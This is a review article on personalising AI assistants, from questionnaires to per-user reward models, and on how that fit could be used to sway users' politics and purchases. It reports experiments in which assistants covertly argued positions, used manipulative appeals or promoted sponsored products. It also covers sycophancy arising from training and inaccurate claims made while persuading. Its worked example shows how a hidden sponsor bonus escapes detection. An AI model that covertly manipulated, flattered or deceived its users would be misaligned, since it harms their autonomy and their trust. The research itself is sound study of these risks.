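# Personalised AI assistants and the manipulation of their users: political influence, product promotion and filter bubbles

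## What a personalised assistant is and how it could mislead its user

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. Most early assistants treated every user alike. A personalised assistant adapts its answers to each user, based on information it has or infers about them. For example, it can give one person short, joking explanations and another long, technical ones, or leave nuts out of recipes for a user who once mentioned a nut allergy.

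Fitting an assistant to its user could also serve somebody else. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (August 2025) tuned an assistant to one person using a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions. The team, centred on NAVER Labs Europe, a corporate research laboratory, calls this "a powerful capability" in the paper's ethical statement and warns that it could be misused to influence political views during an election, promote deceptive products in fraudulent schemes, and reinforce filter bubbles. A filter bubble is the narrowing of what a person sees when software selects for their existing tastes or views.

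This is a forecast. The paper's experiments involved no attempt to persuade anyone, and its users were invented profiles whose choices another language model filled in. Judging the forecast requires other kinds of evidence. It also requires separating two questions that people often confuse: how much a conversation with an AI can influence someone, and how much greater that influence is when the assistant knows who they are.

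### How an assistant comes to fit one person

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines personalisation as an AI system adapting its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. Systems can do this in several ways, which store the information in different places.

The simplest way to personalise an assistant is to put facts about the user into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Users can write these facts themselves, for instance in ChatGPT's "custom instructions". The company can also add them to the system prompt, its standing instructions to the assistant, which users normally don't see. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such an assistant for an experiment. Participants spent a median of 26 minutes on a survey about their lives and personalities, a language model turned the answers into a written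 portrait ("likes mental challenges"), and the assistant received that portrait at the start of every conversation. The model itself doesn't change, so deleting the portrait removes the personalisation.

An assistant can also build a profile from memory, without a form. It stores notes on past conversations and uses them in later ones. In the same experiment, a second group had an assistant that started with no information about them. After the first day it received a running summary, which the researchers regenerated at the end of each day. Because this kind of profile is built from whatever users happen to mention, they may know less about what is in it than people who filled in a questionnaire.

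The third route is training. A user picks the best of two or more possible answers. From a set of these preference judgements, a developer can build a reward model, which scores new answers by how much that user would probably like them, and then steer the assistant towards high-scoring answers. Thonet and colleagues use this method. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared several routes. Participants talked in tandem to four models: one that was unpersonalised, one tuned on many people's pooled preferences, one tuned with weights for the participant's own past choices, and one personalised through its prompt. They then ranked the four by preference, and again by how likely each seemed to know their tastes. The pooled model is an important comparison because an assistant can please someone just by having learned what most people like.

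What the assistant has learned about its user also matters. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between adapting to a user's style preferences, to facts about the user, and to the user's values or ideology. The invented users in the *FaST* experiments differed only in the style they preferred: child-friendly or expert, brief or detailed, funny or impersonal. A preference for short, funny answers reveals little about which argument about taxes would persuade someone.

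### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does. Much of it is harmless, and an assistant that never tried it would be a poor adviser. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a fitness assistant to show how persuasion can become harmful. The assistant might get its user to exercise more in any of three ways. It can explain that exercise is good for the heart, which is rational persuasion because the user can weigh the reason and reject it. It can keep quiet about the dangers of overtraining, or play on the user's worries about their body with a pop-up about being "date ready". Both are manipulation, which is persuasion that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. Or it can claim to serve only the user's health when its makers also built it to maximise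 time spent in the app. This is deception, because it gives the user a false belief about what the assistant is for.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. In one influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. However, most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though their targets can see what is happening, so a hidden aim is common in manipulation but not required.

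The disagreement matters in practice for covert persuasion, in which an assistant does not disclose that it is trying to persuade. Such an assistant might use only true facts and sound arguments, all from one side. This counts as manipulation if manipulation is hidden influence, but if manipulation is trickery, it depends on whether the selection leaves the user with a distorted picture. A company could answer that every reply has to mention something first, so no reply is neutral. Defenders of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented) make the same argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. Passengers on a packed subway car inevitably bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

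Researchers also cannot tell manipulation from honest argument by counting how many people changed their minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro pursued a covert goal. In one condition, the instructions also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, it used such techniques in 30.3% of its replies with that instruction and 8.8% without it. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions in how often participants' policy beliefs changed. A change in opinion is evidence of persuasion, but showing that the assistant manipulated someone requires examining what it wrote. The paper also distinguishes harm in the process from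 harm in the outcome, since manipulation wrongs a person by subverting their reasoning even when the resulting choice does them no damage.

### Who might misuse the fit

**The company that runs the assistant** has the most direct control over it, because it sets the system prompt, the training and the memory. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode as an illustration of a widely shared fear that a company could steer what millions of users believe. Grok's insertions were clumsy and obvious, but a subtler bias in which sources and arguments an assistant emphasises would be harder to spot. A company that tries this still risks losing customers if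 they notice.

An advertiser or political campaign can pay the company that runs an assistant for favourable treatment. It can also try to get that treatment for free by shaping the web pages that assistants consult, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. The advertiser or campaign may never see the user's profile, but an assistant that already tailors its answers will tailor their message too.

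A fraudster can run their own assistant, with no large company's rules to follow and no reputation to protect. They would start with no data on their users, whereas a big provider may hold months of each user's conversations. A personalisation method that needs only a few dozen answers from each user therefore helps newcomers most. The fraudster would still have to attract victims and get them to answer the questions.

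An assistant may mislead its user without anyone intending it. If people give higher marks to answers that agree with them, training on those marks pushes an assistant towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues cited evidence that models trained on human feedback mirrored users' opinions. Gabriel and colleagues add that manipulation can result from a badly specified training goal, the trust that personalisation builds, or design meant to keep people engaged. Training on one person's judgements could make the problem worse, since no other raters would dilute that person's biases. This is also the most likely origin of a filter bubble.

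### From profile to lasting effect

Any of these actors can sway someone through personalisation only if several steps succeed in order, and a failure at any step stops the process. Different kinds of study test different steps.

| What has to happen | Studies that test it | What they tend to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant learns something useful about the person | Technical demonstrations; observation of what assistants in use store | Whether that knowledge helps to persuade |
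| Its answers change as a result | Technical demonstrations; side-by-side comparisons of models | Whether the new answers alter anyone's views or choices |
| The person meets those answers in ordinary use | Field trials; observation of assistants in use | Whether habits will stay the same as assistants spread |
| The person's view or purchase changes | Survey and shopping experiments; field trials | In the experiments, whether the conversation would ever have happened unprompted |
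| The change lasts | Follow-up surveys; longer field trials | Anything beyond a few weeks or months |

Survey experiments don't test whether people would encounter the message in ordinary use, because researchers pay participants to have the conversation. Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 people who used a purpose-built assistant for their own everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy to prompt it.

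To learn whether a change in opinion lasts, researchers have to measure it again later. In a side experiment on the same platform, participants had to discuss social media with an assistant biased in favour of social media, and about three-fifths of the resulting shift in opinion remained three weeks later.

The sequence is slightly different for filter bubbles, because nobody has to change their mind. The harm may be that a person keeps a view, or holds it more strongly, when more varied information would have changed it. The proper comparison is with what the same person would have seen without personalisation. Most of the evidence on this comes from recommender systems, which select and rank posts, videos or products for each user.

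### How to read the results

In most of the experiments, a computer randomly assigns participants either to the treatment or to a control group that goes without it. Any difference between the groups beyond chance then comes from the treatment. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 participants asked an assistant for relationship advice every day. Those with a personalised assistant felt steadily closer to it, but so did the control group, whose assistant remembered nothing from one day to the next. Without the control group, this growing closeness would have seemed to come from personalisation rather than repeated contact.

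The choice of control group also determines what an experiment measures. That trial compared personalised with unpersonalised assistants, so it measured what personalisation adds. In the manipulation experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided information cards, so they measured what a conversation adds to one-sided text. Velez and colleagues compared an assistant that had secret instructions with the same assistant without them. Participants in every group could bring over their preferences from an assistant they already used, so the result doesn't show what personalisation contributed.

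In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one to keep. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Of the people who used a search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used an assistant instructed to promote them. Subtracting one figure from the other gives a gap of 38.8 percentage points. The rate also nearly tripled, but a ratio can make a small difference look large when the starting figure is low, so percentage points are the safer guide.

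Each figure is an estimate from a sample, and its 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the search page is 18.3% to 26.5%, which includes the 20% expected by chance, so the favourable placement may have had no effect. The interval for the persuading assistant is 56.4% to 65.9%, well above chance.

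Effects on opinions measured on a scale are given in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the usual spread of answers in a group, so an effect of 0.1 moves the average by a tenth of that spread. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation, given to a separate group at the end, moved it by 0.36. On their five-point scale, that is about 0.05 of a point against 0.49. If answers follow a bell curve, the smaller effect would move a person from the exact middle of the group to ahead of about 51% of it, and the larger effect to ahead of about 64%.

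The researchers also recast the results as an imaginary vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points (interval 16.9 to 24.9), and the covert campaign shifted it by 1 point (interval −1.6 to 3.7). Because the covert campaign's interval includes zero, the vote measure alone cannot show that the campaign had any effect. On the finer opinion scale, the campaign's effect was barely statistically significant under the researchers' one-sided test, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation. Statistical significance doesn't measure importance, and a shift of one point, if real, could still decide a close election.

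Finally, 0.034 is an average over everyone whose assistant had the secret instructions, including people who never encountered the argument. Being in that group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives roughly 0.07, which estimates the effect on people who encountered the argument because of the instructions, assuming the instructions affected no one else. That is only about a fifth of the effect of the single open conversation, so the rarity of openings explains only part of the gap.

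## How an assistant is fitted to one person from a few dozen judgements

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, far too many to set from a few dozen judgements by one person. Researchers therefore work out in advance the main ways in which answers differ, such as length, formality or humour. They then use the person's judgements only to estimate how much that person cares about each one.

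### From choices to scores

The method starts with a user's preference judgements. To learn from a choice between two answers, A and B, researchers assume that every answer has a score for that user, written r(A) or r(B), and that higher-scoring answers usually win. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes this exact:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

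P is a probability, and the function sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the person picks each 50% of the time. If one answer leads by 1 point, the person picks it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2 points, about 88%. The formula therefore allows for people who don't always choose the same way.

Training uses the formula in reverse. It starts with the choices people made and adjusts the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. Developers usually train a single reward model on everyone's choices, which causes problems when people disagree. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. A shared model gives both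 answers about the same score, so it suits neither user.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. An assistant that always gives the majority's choice disappoints 49% of its users. If it instead gives each answer in proportion to its support, it disappoints everyone about half the time.

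Training a separate reward model for each person fails because each person provides too little data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), such a model needed more than 500 comparisons from a single user to perform well.

### Shared features and personal weights

Both teams arrived at the same solution at about the same time. They describe each answer by a list of numbers, called its features, and each person by a matching list of weights. The person's score for an answer is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight:

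r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ (phi) stands for the features and w for the weights. A positive weight means the person likes a feature, a negative weight means they dislike it, and a weight near zero means they don't care about it.

The first stage needs many raters, who compare pairs of answers. An anonymous label links each choice to its rater. A computer learns the features and the raters' weights together from these records. Raters don't have to explain their choices, and nobody has to name the features in advance. The developer then freezes the features so that later training cannot change them.

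In the second stage, a new person compares a few pairs. Since the features are now fixed, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w · (φ(A) − φ(B)))

and the only unknown is w. Finding it is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of numbers. If the user keeps choosing the shorter of two otherwise similar answers, the weight on length falls. A model with 32 features has only 32 numbers to find. The problem is also convex, which means that a search for better weights cannot get stuck on a solution that merely beats its neighbours.

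Barreto and colleagues tested this with invented users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The reward model had no access to this list and had to learn its own features from other invented users' choices. After 10 ranked pairs from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices, compared with 50% for guessing. It adapted well with 30 pairs, and more pairs helped only slightly.

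The method needed labels showing which rater made each choice. A reward model trained on pooled choices without them, with only its last layer refitted to each new user, did no better than a model with no personalisation. Pooling seems to average away the differences between raters that the weights are meant to capture.

The team also derived how the prediction error shrinks as data accumulate. More choices from the same raters eventually stop helping, but more raters keep reducing the error, so a fixed budget is best spent on many raters who each judge very little. This affects who could misuse the method, because the main expense is the pool of raters, which a large company can gather from its own users. Once someone has the features, fitting them to one more person costs almost nothing.

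### Choosing the next question

A user will answer only so many questions, so each one should reveal as much as possible. PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), a method from Shenfeld and colleagues, therefore uses the answers so far to choose the next question. After each answer, it calculates the best-fitting weights and a range of other weights that remain plausible. It then calculates how much the predicted preference for each possible next pair could vary across that range, and asks the user about the pair with the largest variation.

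Suppose a user has compared several long answers with short ones, but never a formal answer with a casual one. The user's weight on length is then fairly certain, but their weight on formality could be almost anything. The most informative pair of answers to show next therefore differs in formality and matches in length.

PReF keeps a matrix H, a grid of numbers that records how much it has learned about each combination of features. If d is the difference in features between two answers, the uncertainty about that pair is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d). It is large when d points in a direction that earlier questions barely covered. PReF finds the least-covered direction and generates two answers at opposite ends of it. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

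Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the method on 28 volunteers, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. The features came from users simulated by OpenAI's model GPT-4o, with assigned traits such as "formal" or "humorous". Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the weights, whereas the paper's headline figure is personalisation from 10 answers. The other 15 pairs compared GPT-4o's default answer with a version rewritten to fit the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the rewritten version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

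Some volunteers chose the fitted version almost every time, while others had almost no preference. The trial never showed volunteers a version fitted to somebody else as a control, so some of the 67% may come from changes that most of these volunteers would have liked, rather than from a fit to each one.

The team could not retrain GPT-4o, which belongs to OpenAI, so they produced the fitted answers by asking it for many rewritten versions with different traits and using the weights to select one. An outsider with ordinary paid access to a commercial model could do the same, which makes the method easier to misuse.

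*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of questions further with CAPE, a method that asks users directly about their preferences instead of showing them pairs. CAPE first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so a user's answer to one question helps CAPE predict their answers to questions it never asks.

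After five questions, answers written with CAPE's predicted profile scored 80.8% for agreement with simulated users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a rival method trained by trial and error to ask questions. CAPE's model of how preferences cluster in a population has about 12,000 adjustable numbers, while the rival has 8 billion. Knowing these clusters evidently helped more than using a large model.

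### FaST and its readable features

The features in PReF and in Barreto and colleagues' method are numbers learned by a neural network, and their meaning is not obvious. Shenfeld and colleagues had to ask GPT-4 to guess what PReF's features stood for, and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". Thonet and colleagues' method, FaST (Feature-aware Sampling and Tuning), uses features described in plain words. It also needs no pool of raters, which removes the main cost for a newcomer.

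FaST starts with a questionnaire that is the same for every user and offers three or four possible answers to each question. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire, without seeing anyone's choices, and lists 20 features on which the answers differ. One might be "How much humor or playfulness is present in the explanation?" A smaller language model then rates every answer on each feature from 1 to 5. FaST averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, which keeps information that a single rating would lose when, for example, a 3 and a 4 are about equally likely.

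Next, the user picks a favourite answer to each question, and FaST finds the 20 weights that make those picks most probable. Since there are more than two options, it uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(answer k chosen) = e^(r(k)) / (e^(r(1)) + e^(r(2)) + … + e^(r(K)))

K is the number of options. With two options, this reduces to the original formula.

In the last step, the assistant writes several answers to each question, the fitted reward model ranks them, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers like the top-ranked ones. FaST repeats this cycle several times. The user ends up with their own version of the assistant, which could run on their own device.

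Thonet and colleagues built two datasets. One had eight invented users, each with a preferred style of explanation, and the other had ten characters from a fantasy role-playing game who chose what to do in dangerous situations. GPT-4o made the choices for all of them. FaST learned from 50 questions per user in the first dataset and 64 in the second, then predicted each user's choices on new questions.

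It picked the right explanation from four options 75.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For the fantasy characters, it picked the right action from three options 69.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It was about as accurate on the explanations with only 16 questions.

A comparison with a conventional reward model trained on the same choices shows why having few weights helps. In the explanation data, the conventional model matched 99.6% of its training choices but only 72.0% of new ones, because it had partly memorised the questions. Fitting all eight users also took about 50 minutes on a specialised chip, while FaST found their weights in about 7 seconds on an ordinary processor. The 7 seconds don't include the later retraining of the assistant, which takes far more computing.

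The retrained assistants adapted to their users. When asked what civil engineering is, the standard assistant described "the application of scientific and mathematical principles". The version for a user who liked short, funny, child-friendly answers began, "Imagine planning and building the superhighways, bridges, and skyscrapers of our world". A language model used as a judge rated one version of FaST above the standard assistant in 73.8% of comparisons on the explanations and 80.5% on the fantasy game.

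However, a simpler method that trained the assistant directly on the user's choices did slightly better on the explanations, at 75.8%. GPT-4o won 95.8% of comparisons on the explanations when the researchers simply gave it the user's description. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4o was a far stronger model than the small one that FaST retrained. Even so, an operator who already has a good description of someone may have little need for a questionnaire. Operators of commercial assistants that store notes about their users already have such descriptions.

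### Newer methods, and tests on real people

The models in these 2025 experiments are now old. Newer methods predict simulated users' choices better, but the gains on real people have been small.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum of features but improves the starting weights. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, starts from weights that a small adjustment can fit to many different users. On PRISM, a collection of real people's ratings of chatbot answers, it correctly predicted 65.2% of choices by people whose ratings were not used in the main training. A single model for everyone predicted 64.2% correctly, and several earlier personalised methods did no better than that.

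With simulated users, the differences are much larger. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on three artificial benchmarks. The paper's own method, P-TTT, makes a small, quick change to the model's internal settings for each pair a user has judged. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly with the smaller of the two base models tested. Guessing would get 50%.

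| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| User's past choices placed in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

Personalising an assistant by putting a user's past choices in the prompt worked poorly. To find out why, Wang and colleagues swapped the labels on those choices, so that every preferred answer appeared as a rejected one. The prompt now described a user with the opposite tastes, yet about 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The predictions depended on the text of the examples and very little on which answer the user had preferred.

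In their earlier experiment, Barreto and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance with 10 ranked examples in the prompt. We can't infer from either result how well the leading models of late 2026 would do, because Wang and colleagues used very small models, and Barreto and colleagues' users had odd tastes, such as a fondness for adverbs, that would be hard for anyone to guess.

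The largest test on real people is the four-way comparison in *PRISM-X*, whose 530 participants had first rated chatbots two years earlier, in 2023. They rated each conversation from 0 to 100 without knowing which model was which. The individually fitted model scored 5.8 points higher than the standard, unpersonalised one but only about 1.5 points higher than the one trained on pooled ratings, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like.

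The model personalised through its prompt scored 3.6 points below the standard one, largely because its answers were shorter. The researchers personalised fairly small models with simple prompts, so this result may not apply to the best commercial assistants. The two-year gap may also have hurt the individually fitted model, although 92% of participants said their earlier written preferences still described them.

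As a side effect, the two models trained on people's ratings were more sycophantic than the other two, and participants rated them higher for it.

Simulated users make personalisation look much more effective than real users do. This is because their designers usually build them from a few traits on which they differ sharply, and apply those traits consistently. Real people agree on a lot and are less consistent. In *PRISM-X*, participants ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 69% of the time. The study also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite of the four models 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The simulations did put the four models in roughly the right order overall, so they are useful for comparing methods on average but are poor substitutes for individuals.

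*UPSHIFT* (2026) does without a questionnaire and learns from ordinary follow-up remarks, such as a request for a simpler explanation. It compares the model's internal state during its first answer with its state during the revised one. It then averages these differences over many conversations and adds the average to the model's internal state when the model answers a new question. In a test with 40 simulated users, this raised one model's Elo rating, a measure best known from chess, from 1364 to 1605. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 80% of head-to-head comparisons.

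If this also works on real people, a fraudster would no longer have to persuade victims to fill in a form. People seem to be wary of methods that infer their preferences without asking. *PRISM-X* participants rated the acceptability of these methods at 53 out of 100 on average, compared with 74 for personalisation based on their deliberate input.

### Taste in answers and openness to persuasion

Almost all of these methods learn how a person likes to be spoken to. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the preferences as tone, verbosity, formality and rhetorical structure. Someone who knew these could write a message that the person would find more pleasant to read, and perhaps be more likely to finish, but would still know little about which arguments persuade that person.

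Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, went beyond style and fitted answers to the values of 152 people from a nationally representative survey. A value profile records how much importance a person gives to broad aims such as security, tradition or achievement. They tested their method on 1,501 situations in which such values conflict. For each situation, the method selected only the relevant values and adapted the answer to them. This worked better than putting the person's whole profile in the prompt or using demographic information.

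A person's values are more relevant to politics than a taste for short answers. An assistant that knows a user cares most about security could present a policy to them as a matter of safety, and to somebody else as a matter of fairness. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh took the profiles from a survey rather than inferring them from a few choices between answers. They measured whether the answers matched people's values, but did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

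A reward model predicts which answer a person will prefer, but people can enjoy an answer without believing it and be persuaded by one they dislike. None of these experiments measured participants' opinions before and after a conversation, or gave them anything to buy.

### How a hidden bonus could exploit the fit

Even so, a model of someone's taste could help an operator who wants to favour a sponsor without being noticed. The following example is the author's own, with invented numbers. An assistant scores answers on two features, how direct they are and how much jargon they contain. One user's weights are (1.0, −0.5), so this person likes directness and mildly dislikes jargon. The assistant has two possible answers to a question about which vacuum cleaner to buy:

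- Answer A has features (0.8, 0.2) and scores 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7.
- Answer B, which recommends a sponsor's product, has features (0.6, 0.4) and scores 1.0 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

An honest assistant would show A. Now the operator secretly adds a bonus of 0.5 to any answer that favours the sponsor. This lifts B to 0.9, so the assistant shows B. The user's own scores have not changed, and A still leads by 0.3 on them. According to the Bradley-Terry formula, the user would prefer B in about 43% of comparisons (sigmoid(−0.3) ≈ 0.43).

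A single exchange is therefore weak evidence of bias. B is a reasonable answer, and a user who saw both might well have chosen it. To detect the bias, someone would have to notice that the assistant's choice wins about 43% of such comparisons instead of the 57% expected from an honest assistant. By a standard sample-size calculation, that would take about 70 side-by-side comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the bias and a 5% risk of a false alarm. In an ordinary conversation, the user sees only one answer, so they cannot make the comparison.

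Fitting the assistant to each user helps to hide the bias. A bonus of 0.5 can change the outcome only when the sponsored answer trails by less than 0.5, so the user would have preferred that answer at least 38% of the time without the bonus. If the weights are accurate, the bonus promotes the sponsor only to people who hardly mind. An assistant that used the same bonus with one set of weights for everyone would sometimes show the sponsored answer to people who clearly disliked it, and some of them might complain. Readable features like FaST's would reveal the bonus only if the operator listed it among them.

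## Survey experiments on political persuasion, and what personalisation adds

Survey experiments measure whether an AI changes people's minds. Researchers ask participants for their opinion on a political issue, have an AI argue for one side, and then ask again. To measure how far the AI moved opinion, they compare these participants with people who heard no argument. To measure what personalisation adds, they compare an AI that has information about the participants with one that doesn't. One widely quoted figure, an 81.2% rise in the odds of agreement, doesn't come from either comparison.

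### How far one conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments, which took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. In them, 76,977 adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

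Hackenburg and colleagues report that reading a 200-word argument by OpenAI's model GPT-4o moved participants 6.1 points compared with the control group. Participants who had a conversation with GPT-4o instead moved about 9 points, 2.9 more than those who read the argument. For the newer GPT-4.5, the effect was 6.9 points for the written message and about 10.5 for the conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or roughly three to four points.

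An earlier, smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither interactive exchanges nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. A gap of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample, so the British result is the better guide to the effect of interaction.

We can judge whether nine points is a lot by comparing it with the effect of campaign advertisements. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a 30- to 60-second campaign video. Newer models have been more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies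 on 19,145 people in August and November 2025.

In the August experiment, some chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Support rose by 20.3 percentage points after a conversation and by 13.5 after a video of a human advocate. Other chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and opposition rose by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers used an estimate from the 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

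These figures are on a different scale from the British ones, so a 20-point result in one study is not twice a 10-point result in the other. Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who supported a position, so someone who moved from "neutral" to mild agreement counted fully as a new supporter. The British team averaged small movements along a 100-point scale.

People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the advertisements. The median conversation lasted seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. An advertisement takes less than a minute, but it can reach people who would never start a conversation about tuition fees.

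In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. The averages are uncertain by several points, but the order was the same on both issues. Across both experiments, the researchers noted only one refusal, in which Claude set out both sides of the argument instead of pushing one. Participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show how long the effects lasted.

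*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether AI can shift views about candidates, which may be firmer than views about the details of tuition policy. Before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, voters had brief conversations with an AI that favoured one of the two leading candidates. In all three countries, voters moved towards the candidate they liked less, as Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Donald Trump's supporters moved about 4 points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, while opposing voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because that race was the most familiar and polarised of the three.

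### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that adapt to the listener did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

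The evidence was often wrong. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. But an automated fact-checker, whose ratings largely agreed with those of two professionals, rated only 62% of these claims as accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers found moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, but nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

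Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims may simply be a by-product of making so many claims. Even so, an operator who trains an assistant only to persuade could spread misinformation without intending to.

In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to the publisher's summary on Nature Asia (2025), even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

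The finding about facts is less clear for newer models. Chen and colleagues reused the British team's instruction word for word and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition, showed larger shifts in opinion, while those with more sources and numbers did not. But the study did not assign these strategies at random, and a chatbot may well suggest a petition because the person already seems convinced.

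Reward models offer another way to make an assistant more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how far an answer would change someone's mind, instead of how much the person would like it. At every turn, the assistant drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

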